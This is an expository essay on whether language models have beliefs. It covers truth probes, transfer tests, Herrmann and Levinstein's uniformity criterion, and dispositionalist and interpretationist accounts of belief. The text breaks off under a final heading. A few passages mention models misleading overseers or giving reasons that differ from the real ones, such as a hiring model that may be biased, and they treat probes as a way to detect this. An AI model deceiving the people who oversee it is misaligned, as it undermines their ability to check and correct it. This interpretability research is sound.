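# Uniformity as a requirement on belief in language models

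## Background on probes and theories of belief

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In doing so, it produces many internal states, and researchers have tried to determine from these states whether the model takes a given sentence to be true. They usually use a probe, a small classifier separate from the model that takes an internal state as input and outputs "true" or "false". Suppose a probe classifies almost every statement about the locations of cities correctly but does no better than chance on statements about numbers, although the model answers questions about both quite well. This would raise the question of whether the model has beliefs about both cities and numbers, only about cities, or about neither.

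In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (*Minds and Machines*), Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose that truth should have one consistent representation across subject domains, and that the same method should decode it in each. They call this requirement uniformity. The representation in the example fails it, but some philosophers could still attribute beliefs about numbers to the model. Some locate belief in what a system does, so they consider a probe's failure irrelevant. Others require an inner representation but see no reason why one kind should serve every subject. Who is right depends partly on what a belief is and partly on what a probe measures.

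### Reading a model's activations

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a long series of steps called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

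The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, written *h* from here on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) most closely examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. If each word and the full stop count as one token, "Paris is in France." has five tokens, and the model computes 160 vectors, or about 655,000 numbers, to read it.

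Poulis and colleagues, like several groups before them, give the probe the vector at the final token, which in their data is always the full stop. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the vector at "Paris" is computed without the later word "France", when there is no claim to assess yet. The vector at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. The choice of layer is less settled, since truth may become readable at different layers for different kinds of statement.

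A linear probe is then a single formula:

p(true) = sigmoid(w·(h − mean))

*mean* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 giving one half. The probe receives only *h*, not the statement itself. To train the probe, researchers feed the model statements that they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and adjust *w* until the true statements get probabilities near 1 and the false ones near 0. Poulis and colleagues had 1,594 statements about city locations, half of them true; they trained on 1,116 and kept the other 478 for testing.

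Poulis and colleagues define *w* as the truth direction at the layer in question. "Direction" is accurate because the score measures how far an activation lies from the average along *w*. Calling it "truth" is a stronger claim, since the labels record what the experimenters know about the world, and training will find whatever separates the two groups of sentences, which might be truth or something that correlates with it in that set.

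### An example in two dimensions

The figures in the table are all invented, for a model whose activations have two numbers instead of the thousands in a real one. The first four rows are the city statements that researchers train a probe on, and the last four are sums.

| Statement | Label | h | h − mean | Score with w = (1, 0) | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
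| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 3) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | true | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | true | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 + 3 = 6 | false | (3, 0) | (1, −2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 + 4 = 9 | false | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.27 |

The average city activation is (2, 2). Among the city statements, the first number is high for truths and low for falsehoods, while the second depends only on whether the statement is about Paris or Tokyo. The direction that separates true from false is therefore w = (1, 0). For "Paris is in France" the score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88. The probe classifies all four city statements correctly.

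A transfer test applies a probe trained on one domain to statements from another. The city probe fails this test on sums. It gives both the correct and incorrect versions of "2 + 3" a probability of 0.73, and both versions of "4 + 4" a probability of 0.27, so its output depends on which sum is used but not on whether the answer is right. Yet the second component of the activations does separate correct sums from incorrect ones. A probe trained on the sums would learn w = (0, 1) and make no mistakes.

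The direction (1, 1) gives true statements scores of 3 and 1 and false statements scores of −1 and −3, for both cities and sums. One probe can therefore handle both domains, although neither the city probe nor the sum probe does. Failed transfer shows only that the direction found in one domain does not work in the other. To find out whether some third direction works in both, a researcher has to look for it.

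### Measuring transfer

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Two true and two false statements make four true-false pairs. On cities, the probe above scores the true statement higher in all four, so its AUROC is 1. On sums, it orders one pair correctly, reverses one and ties two, which gives 2/4, or 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying *w* by ten or subtracting a different mean would change the probabilities but not the AUROC.

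When the scores of the true statements and of the false ones each follow a bell curve, AUROC can also be calculated with a formula that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) use in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* to analyze transfer. The formula is AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. AUROC is 0.5 when there is no gap, about 0.76 when the gap is one standard deviation, and about 0.92 when it is two.

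A probe with an AUROC of 0 ranks every false statement above every true one, so it separates the two perfectly but with the wrong sign. Suppose correct sums lay where false city statements lie, and incorrect sums where true ones do. The city probe would then score 0 on sums, and anyone who knew to reverse its answers would have a perfect classifier. Herrmann and Levinstein say explicitly that a flipped sign counts as a different way of decoding. A decoding method in their sense is thus the whole rule for getting from activations to an answer, including the layer, the token, the probe and the sign.

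One can also compare two probes without testing either, by measuring the angle between their directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the example, the cosine similarity is 0 between the city and sum directions, and about 0.71 between each of them and the shared direction (1, 1).

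A cosine near 0 between two domains' probe directions does not prove that the domains encode truth differently. Suppose that the activations for some domain vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.2 along the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but the scores they give depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, so both rank the statements in nearly the same order. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend a version of cosine similarity that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it. The formula is u·Mv / (√(u·Mu) √(v·Mv)), where u and v are the two directions and M is the covariance matrix of the activations. In this example it gives 0.98. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of real domains, including a pair where transfer reached an AUROC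 of 0.99. When cosine similarity and transfer results conflict, transfer is the better evidence because it directly tests whether a probe works in another domain.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Even a probe with perfect transfer would leave something out. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out, decoding on its own is correlational. It can establish that information is present in the activations, but the model may make no use of it. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly ask for more than a successful probe. They set four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like:

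- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they fit together logically, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning does not change the result.
- Uniformity: truth has a consistent representation across domains, and the same decoding method reads it in all of them.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to output.

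Each of the four requirements comes in degrees. The better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model contains a representation that does well on all four. Uniformity differs somewhat from the other three because it partly concerns what investigators can read from the model, as well as what the model does.

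### Three theories of belief

The criteria concern internal representations, which not every theory of belief includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes representationalism as the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right role, for instance by being available for inference and planning. On this view, the case of the cities and the numbers depends on which representations the model contains and how it uses them, and a probe is one way to find out.

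Dispositionalism holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer of it would, which includes assenting when asked, showing surprise on learning otherwise, and relying on it in carrying out plans. On this view, inner structure matters only so far as it produces those dispositions, so a model that had them for claims about cities and claims about numbers would have beliefs about both, regardless of a probe's results.

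According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs attributed to it in the best overall interpretation of its behaviour. The best-known defenders of this view are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. An interpretationist would ask whether attributing beliefs about numbers to the model makes sense of the pattern in its output.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) group the last two views together as superficialism in their encyclopedia article *Belief*. On such views, having a belief is rather like having a personality trait, in that no one expects to find a single inner state that makes a person extraverted. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add that the older literature tended to grant beliefs to chess computers and thermostats only on a sufficiently dispositionalist view. They think language models challenge this assumption, because the models' inner representations may be rich enough to satisfy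 a representationalist too.

### Content and attitude

Belief is what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a state that combines a content with an attitude toward it. The content is a proposition, such as that it will rain today. The attitude is how the system holds that content. One person believes that it will rain, another hopes so, and a third merely supposes it to work out whether a match would go ahead. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to AI systems and warns that finding a proposition represented in a system does not show how the system uses it. The proposition could be a goal, part of the system's model of the world, a probability estimate or a supposition.

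A truth direction, if a model has one, would represent the model's attitude to a statement. It would mark whether the model accepts the statement without indicating what the statement says. In the table, the city probe gives "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" the same score of 2, so a reader could not tell from the score which sentence the model was processing. That information is in the second number, which the probe ignores. Uniformity therefore requires a common mark of acceptance, and a model could meet this requirement while representing cities and numbers in entirely different ways.

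A high score alone does not show whether a model accepts a sentence or only supposes it. A model in the middle of a detective story might give a high score to "The butler has the key" because it is treating the sentence as true within the story. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights, the fixed numbers set by training. Because a probe reads activations, it can detect at most a judgement that the model makes while processing the sentence.

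## The case for requiring one method across domains

Herrmann and Levinstein's case for uniformity began with their own experiment, in which probes that seemed to detect truth failed on sentences containing "not". This happened whether the search for belief relied on accuracy or on logical coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose uniformity as part of the remedy.

### The failure on negated sentences

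In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wanted a probe that would detect truth on any topic. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a table, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34 instead of 1. They trained each probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Half the test statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes averaged 71% on one language model and 83% on another.

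This already tested transfer between subjects, but nearly all the statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann, who proposed the uniformity requirement, wanted to see what would happen with negated ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and wrote negated versions of some statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of their probes on scientific facts.

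| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, the training data included affirmative versions of the test facts, such as "The earth orbits the sun", and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than chance on the negated versions of the test facts. In the middle column they did worse than chance, as expected of a probe that responds to whether the words in a sentence usually go together, since adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence but leaves those word associations unchanged.

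Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Their experiment shows that a probe can score above 80% on a topic absent from its training data without detecting truth. It does not show that the model lacks a common representation of truth, because it covered only three late layers and one probe design. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would likely produce better probes, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes evidence that a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic can classify both kinds on other topics.

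### Properties that coincide with truth

More varied data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think it could never solve the whole problem. To score a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence and that the model could plausibly have learned. That excludes "France is hexagonal", which is too vague, and claims about what a higher minimum wage would do, which economists dispute. The remaining statements are an unusual sample because somebody has checked them and most informed people agree about them.

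Suppose one probe responds to truth and another to the property "true and easily verified online". Both output "true" for truths that are easy to look up and "false" for all falsehoods. They disagree only about truths that are hard to verify, which are the cases people would want such a probe for. Researchers cannot label those truths, so the test includes none of them and the two probes get the same score.

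The same goes for "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Negated sentences can rule out a candidate such as "true and contains no negation", but ruling out acceptance by scientists would require statements that researchers confidently label true although scientists reject them. Mistaken labels can even favour the wrong property. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If it is labelled "true", a probe for common belief matches the label, while a probe for truth may not.

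### Coherence without labels

One way round the shortage of labels is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, noted that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and looked for a direction in activation space with the same property. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the questions:

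(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 make the first term zero but give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. The formula doesn't use the right answer. Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than truth would fit this pattern, and their results were encouraging. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71% of the time, against 67% for answers taken from the models' own output.

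But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can fit the pattern. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is exactly zero. This probe is perfectly coherent, but its outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

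The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training produces them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes classified the reviews by what Alice thought. Her opinion is particularly hard to distinguish from truth, because another person's beliefs can be just as coherent as one's own.

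Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result with plain sentences and their negations. Their contrast-consistent probes had a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, and the scoring method makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy. The probes had learned to detect negation. At two of the three layers, their average output was about 0.97 or higher for sentences without a negation and below 0.04 for sentences with one.

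A stricter test of coherence could include "and", "or" and longer combinations. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that many rivals would still pass, among them "true at world *w*", where *w* is some possible world other than the actual one. For example, the statements true in a world where Napoleon won at Waterloo obey every law of logic. They never include both a sentence and its negation, and they include "A and B" exactly when they include both A and B. A test of logical coherence therefore can't establish which world a set of beliefs describes.

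### What uniformity adds

Herrmann and Levinstein want one decoding method to work for subjects as different as the locations of cities, the relative size of numbers and the personal qualities that predict job performance. A perfectly uniform model would have a single direction, at one layer, that represented truth for every sentence. At the opposite extreme, a model would have no consistent direction even within a very narrow domain. They expect actual models to lie somewhere in between.

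Coherence concerns sentences that are logically connected or have the same meaning. For example, a high probability for "Paris is in France" requires a low one for "Paris is not in France". Uniformity concerns sentences that may have no such connection, such as "Paris is in France" and "Seven is larger than two". A probe might handle every logical combination of statements about cities but fail on statements about numbers. It might also do well on affirmative sentences in many subjects but fail on their negations, which is roughly what happened with the rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell probes. The boundary between coherence and uniformity is not sharp, though. Herrmann and Levinstein count a difference in truth direction between affirmative and negated statements about cities as evidence against both. Uniformity is harder to satisfy if negated statements are treated as a separate domain.

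States other than beliefs can also meet some of the criteria without meeting others. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies all four criteria to emotion-like states in language models and reports that the evidence is strongest for use, while uniformity is not yet established.

A flipped sign should count as a different decoding method because a researcher needs labelled examples to know that the probe's answers must be reversed. In a domain without labels, the researcher cannot tell the model's beliefs from their opposites. The rule also affects how to read the early evidence. Burns and colleagues reported that probes trained on one task often worked on very different ones, and suggested that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. Their method does not determine which side of the direction means "yes", so they scored each test set both ways and kept the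 better figure. Two tasks with opposite signs would have looked like successful transfer, although Herrmann and Levinstein would count them as a failure of uniformity.

### Why one method should serve every domain

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for the requirement. The most practical is that it would let researchers read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they do not know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare studying a model to interpreting a speaker whose language nobody understands. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them, and leaves subjects like monetary policy for later. Similarly, researchers test probes on the locations of cities because they know those locations, but they aim to use the probes on questions whose answers they do not know.

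One example is a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The reasons it gives may differ from the ones that produced the recommendation, which could depend on race or gender. If the model represents truth in the same way for claims about candidates as for claims about cities, researchers can use a probe tested on cities to check what the model accepts about a candidate. Otherwise, they need to train a new probe, which requires labels for claims whose truth is in dispute.

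This argument requires a good reason to believe that the uniformity extends to the new domain. Researchers can confirm it only in domains where they have the answers, so extending it to job candidates is an induction from easy cases to hard ones. Uniformity also isn't enough to single out truth. A model might represent "commonly believed" in one consistent way, and a probe for that property would pass on cities, animals and chemical elements alike. Testing in many domains does rule out the many properties that match truth in one subject but not in others. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that uniformity would help with the problem of generalization, which seems right.

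Their next reason is that one should expect a single, unified representation of belief to be uniform. Taken alone, this is close to a definition, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that several representations could together serve as belief. The argument is stronger if one considers how a model might reason across subjects. To assess "Paris is in France and 2 + 3 = 5", a model has to combine a judgment about geography with one about arithmetic. Representing truth in the same format for both subjects would make that easy, because the step that handles "and" could treat the two judgments alike. A model could instead keep two formats and convert between them when it combines judgments, so this does not prove that the format must be common, but it does give researchers a reason to look for a common format at layers where judgments on different subjects come together.

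The remaining reason is that Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation to be useful to investigators, as well as to play a belief-like role inside the model. Suppose a model marked truth in a different place for each sentence, and nobody could predict the next place. They would be willing to think of the model as a whole as somehow tracking truth, but they see no use in saying that it has a representation of truth.

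### How the requirement depends on technique

Because of this concern with usefulness, Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and they say it is perhaps the most likely of their requirements to change as methods improve. The decoding method must always work across a wide range of domains, but it need not be a linear probe at a fixed layer.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw one example from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become more logically complex. A model may first assess A, then B, and then "A and B". A researcher who reads every sentence at the same layer would then get poor results on some of them. Suppose the researcher instead had a theory for choosing the layer, and used it to read simple sentences at layer 12 and conjunctions at layer 16 (the numbers are invented). If this rule worked in every domain,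 Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation highly uniform, even though its layer varies between sentences.

A researcher can use a rule of this kind to decide where to look next, which isn't possible with a list of the layers that worked best for each sentence already tested. The complaint against non-uniform representations is that nobody can predict where to find them, so success on new sentences seems a fair test of whether a complicated procedure counts as one method. Without some such limit, a sufficiently flexible decoder might make the requirement trivial to meet.

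The other example is the sparse autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs each activation using a few components from a large learned set. Researchers often find that a component corresponds to a recognizable feature of the text. If these tools uncovered a shared truth feature that ordinary probes miss, the standard for a uniform representation would change.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge three points against requiring uniformity. First, they write that an LLM could track truth in a "more elaborate and piecemeal way", in which case it would have beliefs in "some" sense but no single representation of them. Second, they acknowledge weak evidence that models are not strongly uniform. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the truth direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities, and one of their hypotheses was that models represent truth linearly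 for various types of statement without having a unified truth feature. Third, Herrmann and Levinstein grant that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories on which belief requires no inner representation.

### Whether usefulness to an observer bears on belief

Whether a model meets the requirement depends on the available techniques, so a model whose weights never change could fail one year and pass the next because somebody invented a better decoder. If uniformity were a condition for having beliefs, the model would gain beliefs without any change inside it. That is hard to accept, because people had beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that explaining people by their beliefs and desires worked well for a long time with almost no access to inner states.

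They reply that investigators have plenty of human behaviour to study but poor access to what goes on inside people, whereas the reverse was true of language models as they saw things in 2024. Models, in their view, did not plan over long periods, had no bodies and only produced probabilities for the next token, and it was not clear that they had preferences. By contrast, in an earlier example from Levinstein and Herrmann, a person who keeps investing in the stock market shows that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so.

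The standard ways of measuring human beliefs through payment do not carry over to language models either. Researchers can ask a person for the probability *x* of a claim and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who gives the claim a probability of 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7, and only 70 cents by announcing 1. More generally, the expected payment is highest when the announced figure equals the person's actual degree of belief, so anyone who wants money has a reason to answer honestly. A model cannot receive the payment, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about it. With a model, however, researchers can read every activation, change it and observe the effect on the output, and they can restart the model from the same state as often as they like.

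Although these are good reasons to look inside a model, failing to find one method that works for every subject does not show that the model lacks beliefs. Scarce behavioural evidence and unreadable representations both make it harder to tell what a system believes, but neither is a fact about its beliefs.

The requirement is easier to defend as a standard for attributing belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that their criteria should pick out representations that can "fruitfully play the role of belief". If no representation in a model does so, they conclude that it would be unhelpful, or much less helpful, to attribute beliefs to the model. On this reading, if a model fails uniformity, attributing beliefs to it would do little to help researchers predict and check what it does, but the model may still have beliefs. This conclusion is weaker than the word "requirement" suggests, but it fits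 the concession about piecemeal truth-tracking. It also removes the oddity about new decoders, because an invention can change which descriptions are useful.

The premise about limited behaviour is also out of date. It is no longer accurate to say that models do no long-term planning, because developers now run them as agents, in software that carries out a model's commands, returns the results and lets it continue, sometimes for hours. An agent repairing a program might read an error message, open one file instead of another, change a line, run the tests and undo the change when they fail. These choices are evidence of what it takes the fault to be, much as the investor's purchases are evidence of what the investor believes about the market.

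More behaviour does not remove every difficulty in the original reply. An agent still cannot collect on a bet, and its preferences may still be unclear. Levinstein and Herrmann also observed that a model can base its response on anything in its input, so no prompt can reveal what the model "really thinks" independently of the context that prompt creates. The same problem arises when an agent has been told to play a part, or when its instructions suggest which actions are expected. A long record of repairing programs may also provide little evidence of what the agent accepts in medicine or history.

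An agent's actions are least helpful for judging what it believes when it has some reason to mislead the people watching it. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief partly to detect deception, and a way of reading beliefs from an agent's internal states that worked in unfamiliar domains would be valuable for that no matter how much the agent did. So for agents, their argument that we need to read beliefs without knowing the answers holds up better than their claim that behaviour offers too little to go on.

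Their criteria apply to a model at a particular time, although they suggest that uniformity might extend to how its beliefs change, a question they left for later work. This question also arises in long tasks, where an agent takes in new information at every step and may reject a claim it accepted an hour earlier. To follow such a change, researchers would need a decoding method whose results keep the same meaning throughout the task, as well as across subjects.

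## Accounts that place belief in behaviour

According to several theories, a belief consists of dispositions to act, speak and reason in certain ways. When an agent is repairing a program, for example, its belief that the fault is in a certain file consists of dispositions to open that file, name it when asked and draw the right conclusions from the tests. These theories do not require uniformity, because a model with the right dispositions has the belief even if it encodes every sentence differently.

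### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has long defended a view of this kind. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) starts from Gilbert Ryle's idea that beliefs are dispositions. Ryle stressed dispositions to outward behaviour, and Schwitzgebel added two other kinds. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for instance by drawing a conclusion.

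His recent example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. Each tendency has exceptions. They may keep quiet if the friend is proud of the purchase, or wear dungarees on purpose to put off a suitor. But anyone who has enough of these tendencies, across a wide range of situations, has the belief.

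For Schwitzgebel, the brain states and low-level architecture behind the pattern don't matter. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he imagines an alien that is as different from us inside as possible but recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy them only as a joke and has the matching experiences. He expects most people to agree that the alien finds them hideous, and to deny this of a creature built just like us that had none of these tendencies.

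He also has a practical argument. Suppose Trina and Jordan have all the same dispositions but different inner architectures, so we say that Trina "believes" plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what they share, and it would soon prove more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves", because we care about what people do, feel and infer. The same reasoning applies to two models that answer, plan and infer alike, even if one has a single truth direction and the other has hundreds.

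Researchers who share Herrmann and Levinstein's purposes would still care which of the two models they had. Schwitzgebel could reply that the models differ only in how easily we can find out what they believe, and this reply seems right.

### Four theses and the problem of tacit belief

Schwitzgebel's main target is a view he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he breaks it down into four theses:

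- Presence: in standard cases, someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in the mind.
- Discreteness: that representation is either there or not there, with few borderline cases.
- Kinematics: rational action comes from beliefs and desires interacting causally in virtue of their specific contents, and rational inference comes from beliefs interacting in the same way.
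- Specificity: any given action or inference comes from activating certain specific representations and not others closely related to them.

The first problem is with Presence. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these claims if asked, and would be surprised to learn that one was false. Yet she can't have stored infinitely many representations. Even without the numbers, her beliefs about the beer vary by brand, price, place, container and so on. Nine such variables with ten values each give a billion combinations.

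Representationalists answered by dividing beliefs into core ones, which a person has stored, and tacit ones, which the person could quickly derive. If Cynthia has stored "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", she can quickly derive the rest. Schwitzgebel thinks this gives up Presence, since nearly all beliefs turn out to be tacit. The division also counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and the digits of 112 add up to 4. Anyone who knows the rule can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people who know it have never believed anything about 112. Schwitzgebel also doubts that any realistic experiment could tell whether Cynthia has stored "beer" and derived "Lucky Lager" or the reverse.

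Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises two further problems. The first is saying which of many nearly equivalent representations caused an action, such as Cynthia getting up for a beer. The second is that beliefs that change gradually, or that a person only half holds, fit badly with Discreteness.

These arguments weaken the case for uniformity less than one might expect. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria come in degrees, so they don't assume Discreteness. A truth direction also doesn't require a stored sentence for each belief. A researcher can give a model the sentence "There are fewer than 101 bottles in the fridge" and read the probe's score, even if nothing in the weights corresponds to that particular sentence. But the problem of tacit belief returns in another form, because a probe detects only judgements that the model makes while reading.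 A high score for "112 is not divisible by 3" therefore doesn't show that the model believed this beforehand. Dispositionalists have no better test, because asking the model whether 112 is divisible by 3 can also prompt it to do the calculation.

In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science identified the structure a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school. His later position is harder to overturn. He now says that finding the neural basis of extraversion would be interesting, but that extraversion would still consist in the dispositions, and he treats belief the same way. On this later view, even a perfectly uniform truth direction would only be the means by which one kind of system comes to have beliefs.

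### Belief without the conscious part

On Schwitzgebel's full account, a system with no conscious experience is at best a borderline believer. He expects no agreement soon on whether AI systems are conscious, so he introduces a second notion, belief\*, which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief\* that P if it meets roughly five conditions:

- It consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks.
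- It often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely outputs denials of P, denials of P's obvious consequences, or claims not to know.
- When P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply some Q that matters to its text, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q more likely later.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

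The conditions place no requirement on how the model encodes P, and they apply to one claim at a time. A model could therefore have beliefs\* about capitals and none about chemistry, whereas in Herrmann and Levinstein's scheme a failure in chemistry counts against the representation as a whole.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In a single reply, the model answered iron, listed manganese, iron and cobalt with their correct atomic numbers, and then answered cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 wavered on whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that such models did not generally meet the conditions, though they probably did for common knowledge such as that Paris is the capital of France. He warned that the situation was changing fast, and developers have since replaced those models with much stronger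 ones, so his conclusion needs testing again.

### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but they assign beliefs and desires together, as parts of one explanation. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. The interpreter works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those aims in the light of those beliefs. On this account, a system is a believer if the method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and it believes that P if the most predictive interpretation includes P among its beliefs.

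Attributing beliefs to something is justified only if it helps us predict what the thing will do. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the attribution adds nothing. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs and desires gives predictions that we could not practically make otherwise.

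Dennett thinks the patterns that the intentional stance picks out are real. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and so can predict how a broker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order, they have missed something objective. Many different arrangements inside the broker could also have produced that order, and they have the pattern of belief and desire in common.

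Interpretation still requires a certain consistency across subjects. Dennett starts by assuming that the system believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and he relaxes this only as far as the behaviour requires. Donald Davidson likewise held that an interpreter has to find a speaker largely consistent and mostly right, since otherwise there would be no reason to hear the speaker's noises as expressing beliefs. David Lewis imagined working out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. The right ones to assign would be those that the person ought to have, given their experience, and that make sense of what they do. Lewis also took beliefs to be inner states with typical causes and effects, so he was not a behaviourist, but different inner states can fill the same role.

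Suppose a model books a trip for three people. It has to combine the claim that Paris is in France with the claim that three tickets at 80 euros cost 240. If it accepted each claim in isolation but ignored one whenever it needed both, an interpreter would have to revise the belief attributions. The interpreter must also apply the same standards to geography as to arithmetic, or almost any attribution would be defensible. Interpretationism therefore requires uniformity in how we attribute beliefs and in how the system behaves, but it allows the encoding to vary as long as the behaviour is coherent.

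### Whether attributing beliefs predicts what models do

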